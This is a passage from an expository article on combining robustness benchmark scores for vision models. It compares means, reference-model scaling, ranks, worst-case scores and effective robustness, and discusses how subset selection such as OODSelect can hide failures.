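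One large difference can also determine which model has the higher plain mean. *Benefit of Structured Representations* (2026) compares an ordinary ConvNeXt with a version built to treat quarter-turn rotations of an image consistently. The modified network leads by 15.26 points on a shift between two collections of dog photographs, 2.25 on tumour slides and 1.49 on scenes, and trails by 4.45 on ImageNetV2. Its mean lead is 3.6 points, but without the dog photographs it would trail by 0.2.

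This sensitivity makes a mean easy to manipulate. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) works out how to top a leaderboard with the least effort by training for particular tests. The developer starts with the test that offers the largest gain, then moves to the next largest, until the total gain equals the model's deficit in the mean times the number of tests. A model that trails by 2 points over ten tests needs 20 points, which can all come from one test. Fine-tuning on LAION-C's distortions raised one network's accuracy on vertical lines by 43 points, which alone would add about 7 points to its mean over the six distortions.

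### Scaling by a reference model

A point of error may mean more on one test than on another. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022), which studies how to combine scores on language tasks, points out that a plain mean treats all the metrics as the same kind of quantity. The mCE divides each error rate by AlexNet's to make corruptions more comparable, so a point of error counts for more on corruptions that AlexNet handled well.

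The choice of reference model can change which model wins. Suppose model A has error rates of 20% and 60% on two tests, and model B has 30% and 45%. If the reference model has error rates of 40% and 90%, A's mean ratio is 0.58 and B's is 0.63, so A wins. If the reference model has 60% on both, A's mean ratio rises to 0.67 while B's stays at 0.63, so B wins. Scaling is easiest to defend when the reference is a real alternative, such as the classifier already in use, because the ratios then show how much of that classifier's error a new model would remove.

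With a geometric mean, the choice of reference doesn't affect how models rank, because changing it multiplies every model's mean by the same factor. *ControlledShifts* (2026), a benchmark for predicting the paths of moving objects, uses a geometric mean to combine results within each benchmark but an ordinary average across benchmarks, so the reference can affect the ranking again. Its "unified robustness score" consists of two numbers, one comparing a model with a naive predictor to measure how well it performs, and one comparing it with the same model trained without the shift to measure how stable its performance is.

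Dividing by a small number can also make an ordinary loss look large. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, tested vision-language models on questions about altered images. They divided each loss of accuracy by the model's visual gain, which is the accuracy it loses when the image is removed. Gemma-3-12B has a mean relative error of 6.4% on one set of questions and 24.2% on the other. Multiplying these by the visual gain gives similar average losses of 2.8 and 2.6 points. The relative errors differ because removing the image lowers accuracy by 44 points on the first set and only 11 on the second.

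A combined score also depends on which tests it includes, whether or not the results are scaled. A network trained with Speckle Noise has a lower (better) mCE than one trained with Style Transfer, 68.3 against 69.3. Its advantage comes entirely from ImageNet-C's three kinds of noise, where it averages 51 against 67. On the other twelve corruptions it does worse, averaging 72.8 against 69.9. If the three kinds of noise counted as one corruption, Style Transfer would have the better overall score.

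Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, showed that this kind of double counting affects much of ImageNet-C. Training on one type of noise also helps on the others, and noise, blur, pixelation and JPEG compression overlap considerably. They split the corruptions into two groups, the eight that overlap most and the other seven. Compared with a plain ResNet-50, DeepAugment lowers the corruption error by 22 points in the first group and 10 in the second. The plain network had a higher error in the first group (81 against 73), so it also had more room to improve there.

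They then looked for corruptions that don't overlap with any of the fifteen and found two, a plain border around the image and a plain square covering part of it. DeepAugment raises the ResNet-50's corruption error from 53 to 60 on borders and from 63 to 72 on squares. AugMix lowers the error on borders by 3 points and leaves the error on squares unchanged. A model can therefore have a much better mCE and still be less robust to a simple alteration that the benchmark leaves out.

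### Ranks and worst cases

Another way to combine scores on incomparable scales is to rank the models on each test and average each model's ranks. This makes sense when one test reports accuracy and another mean average precision, as with the shopfronts and clothes. But a lead of 0.1 points then counts as much as a lead of 10, and the result depends on which other models are compared.

Adding methods to a comparison can change which one has the best mean rank, even if the results of the original methods stay the same. Among DeepAugment, AugMix and Style Transfer, DeepAugment ranks first on ImageNet-R and second on French shopfronts, for a mean rank of 1.5, and AugMix has 2.0. When the plain ResNet-50 and Speckle Noise, the other two models tested on the shopfronts, are added, DeepAugment drops to fourth there and its mean rank becomes 2.5. AugMix stays at 2.0 and now has the best mean rank.

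Arrow's theorem, from voting theory, shows that no rule for combining several rankings of three or more candidates can always respect unanimous preferences, order each pair of candidates using only their order in the individual rankings, and avoid simply copying one of those rankings. In benchmarks, the tests are the voters and the models are the candidates. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) reports that Zhang and Hardt used the theorem to show a trade-off between diversity and stability in benchmarks with many tasks. A suite whose tests produce more varied rankings measures a wider range of things, but its overall ranking changes more easily.

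A worst-case score uses only the condition on which a model does worst. It suits applications where any condition may occur and failure in even one would be unacceptable. Saxena and colleagues report it because a mean can hide rare but severe failures. They tested each model with 133 alterations, counting different strengths of the same alteration separately. Qwen3-VL-4B and Molmo2-8B both answer 88.4% of the unaltered questions correctly on one of the two question sets. Their average losses are also close, at about 1.9 and 2.1 points, but their largest losses are 26.3 and 33.9 points.

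The worst case depends on how strong the tested alterations were, since a stronger one would produce a larger loss. Chance also tends to exaggerate it, because the largest of 133 noisy measurements is likely to be one that sampling error made larger. With 869 questions, a gap of 7.6 points is probably too big to be chance alone, but a gap of 2 or 3 points would mean little. Saxena and colleagues therefore also report how often a model loses more than a tenth of its original accuracy, which happens in 3.8% of the settings for Qwen3-VL-4B and 4.5% for Molmo2-8B.

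### Averaging effective robustness

Averaging effective robustness ρ over several shifts removes most of the advantage that a better classifier has on every test. The average is a reasonable test of whether a training method adds robustness beyond better standard accuracy, provided that the models share a training set and each baseline fits well. But a shift where ρ varies widely among models will dominate the mean. The ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix has a mean ρ of 8.1 points over ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and ImageNetV2, but its ρ on ImageNetV2 is about zero, so the mean would mislead anyone whose images resemble ImageNetV2. Dividing each ρ by its usual spread among models would weight the shifts more evenly, but it would also magnify sampling error on tests like ImageNetV2, where models barely differ in ρ.

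The same name can also refer to different scores. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) defines "effective robustness" as shifted accuracy divided by standard accuracy, and states that this differs from the definition by Taori and colleagues. A model with 80% standard accuracy and 68.6% on ImageNetV2 has an effective robustness of 0.86 as a ratio and zero under Taori and colleagues' definition.

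We can't calculate a mean ρ for the weighting example because nobody has fitted a baseline for French shopfronts. The table uses the gap instead, along with the other rules. Lower values are better throughout the table.

| Way of merging ImageNet-R and French shopfronts | DeepAugment | AugMix |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error (%) | 58.5 | 57.2 |
| Mean error relative to ResNet-50 (%) | 97.3 | 94.9 |
| Mean rank among five networks | 2.5 | 2.0 |
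| Worst error (%) | 59.1 | 58.9 |
| Mean gap from standard accuracy (points) | 39.5 | 40.3 |

AugMix ranks first by every rule except the gap. DeepAugment has the smaller gap on both tests, so its average gap is smaller however the tests are weighted. On the shopfronts, however, DeepAugment's gap is smaller only because it does worse on the standard images.

### Averages inside one test set

A single test set is also an average, taken over different kinds of images. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for parts of shifted test sets where the accuracy line fails. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models on each dataset and recorded which shifted images each model got right. Their method, OODSelect, then gives every image a weight s_j between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights to minimise

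corr(standard accuracy, accuracy on the selected images) + λ(S − Σ s_j)².

The first term is the correlation across models between the two accuracies, both on the probit scale. The second term keeps the selection close to a chosen size S. The final correlation was measured on other models, to check that the pattern wasn't peculiar to the models used in the search.

| Dataset | Correlation on the full shifted test set | Share of images selected | Correlation on the selected images |
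|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.86 | 77% | −0.60 |
| Wildlife cameras (Terra Incognita) | 0.89 | 16% | −0.77 |
| Drawings of objects (PACS) | 0.81 | 8% | −0.33 |

On most of the X-rays, then, models with higher standard accuracy tend to do worse, even though they do better on the full test set. This is possible because a correlation gives the direction and consistency of a trend, but not its size. Suppose a better model loses 2 points on the selected 77% and gains 30 on the remaining 23%. Its overall accuracy still rises by 0.77 × (−2) + 0.23 × 30, or about 5 points.

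Random selections of images kept the strong positive correlation, while the images that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero. OODSelect therefore finds something other than difficult images. The result also held, though more weakly, when the search and the check used models from different architecture families.

It is less clear what the selected images have in common. Among the X-rays, a category of abnormalities around the lungs is somewhat more common in the selection (68%) than in the full set (61%). For the photographs, Salaudeen and colleagues had AI models describe how the selected ones differed, but the results were inconsistent. Wrong labels could also contribute, since a better model is marked down when it correctly recognises a mislabelled image. The check used new models but the same images, so it doesn't show that a hospital could recognise such cases in advance.

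The size of the effect varies too. In PACS, the correlation is already close to zero when the selection covers 60% of the images. Vision-language models used without further training showed positive correlations on the selected images, from 0.62 to 1.00, perhaps because they had already seen these public datasets. Salaudeen and colleagues wrote in the preprint's abstract that the positive correlation "is often" a product of merging different images, but in the published abstract they wrote that it "can be". The published wording fits the evidence better, because the search was designed to find exceptions. Still, the X-ray result means that a hospital whose patients resemble the selected ones could choose the wrong model by relying on average accuracy on shifted data.

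### How recent benchmarks report results

Benchmarks from 2026 report results across shifts in different ways. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) sorts 15 datasets into four groups, with separate test sets for resampled photographs, sketches, renditions and filtered images, and lists accuracy for 15 corruptions. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026), which tests models that control robots from camera images, gives an overall success rate and separate rates for eleven kinds of visual change. According to the paper, a robot may succeed because it has memorised where objects usually are, so a high success rate doesn't always indicate robustness.

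*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) reports separate averages for shifts present from the start of a robot's task and shifts that occur while it is working. The models' average success rates range from 33.9% to 71.2% on the first kind and from 35.3% to 81.8% on the second, and models that do better without a shift don't consistently rank higher on either. Every model succeeds more than 46% of the time on a test with reworded instructions, while one falls to 0% on a test of altered execution. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* concludes that robustness is "inherently multidimensional". The changes in ranking support this, but the difference between easy and hard tests doesn't, because some tests could be harder than others even if robustness were a single quantity.

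Merging results can lose information even when they all come from one kind of shift. Liu and colleagues describe two studies that used adversarial attacks of different strengths and reached different conclusions about whether Transformers resist them better than convolutional networks. Liu and colleagues therefore plot accuracy against attack strength, which shows where the models' ranking changes.

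### A report that serves both purposes

A single score helps a developer choose among hundreds of training runs, because a profile of separate scores doesn't settle the choice when each run leads on at least one shift. Averaging also reduces noise. On a test of 2,000 images with accuracy near 50%, the sampling error is about 2.2 points either way, but the mean of five such tests has an error of only about 1 point if their images are independent. The 75 versions of ImageNet-C reuse the same photographs, so averaging them reduces noise less. Djolonga and colleagues found that all their robustness metrics rank models similarly, so almost any sensible average will separate a weak model from a strong one.

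If one model is better on every shift, it has the highest average under any set of positive weights. A profile shows whether there is such a model, and if there isn't, readers can apply weights that suit their own use. For language benchmarks, *The Flaw of Averages* (Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi, 2025) suggests, as a compromise, reporting the average together with a measure of how evenly performance is spread across subject areas.

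For image classifiers, a short table can show both the score and the profile. The table below compares the accuracies, in per cent, of two ResNet-50s tested by Basart and colleagues. The 95% intervals are calculated from the number of images.

| | DeepAugment and AugMix | ImageNet-21K pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Standard accuracy | 75.8 ± 0.4 | 77.6 ± 0.4 |
| Real Blurry Images | 48.3 ± 3.1 | 45.2 ± 3.1 |
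| ImageNet-R | 46.8 ± 0.6 | 37.2 ± 0.5 |
| ImageNet-A | 3.9 ± 0.4 | 11.4 ± 0.7 |
| Mean of the three shifts | 33.0 | 31.3 |
| Worst shift | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-A |
| Training data | ImageNet and distorted copies | ImageNet-21K, then ImageNet |

The means differ by 1.7 points, but the first network leads by 9.6 on renditions and trails by 7.5 on ImageNet-A. The intervals for the blurred photographs overlap widely, so they don't show which network is better on real blur. A paired comparison might. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* redraws the test images at random 10,000 times, using the same draw for every model, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Images that are hard for both models then affect both scores together, so the difference between the scores is less noisy. Neither kind of interval covers the variation from retraining a network with a new random seed,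 which can be several points on some corruptions.

The last two rows need some explanation in any such report. ImageNet-A is the worst shift for both networks largely because of how its images were filtered. Readers can use the training data to see which tests were unfamiliar to a model. Neither collection here was gathered to include renditions. But a report on a network trained on Instagram or undisclosed web images should include the caveat that ImageNet-R may not have been a shift for that network.
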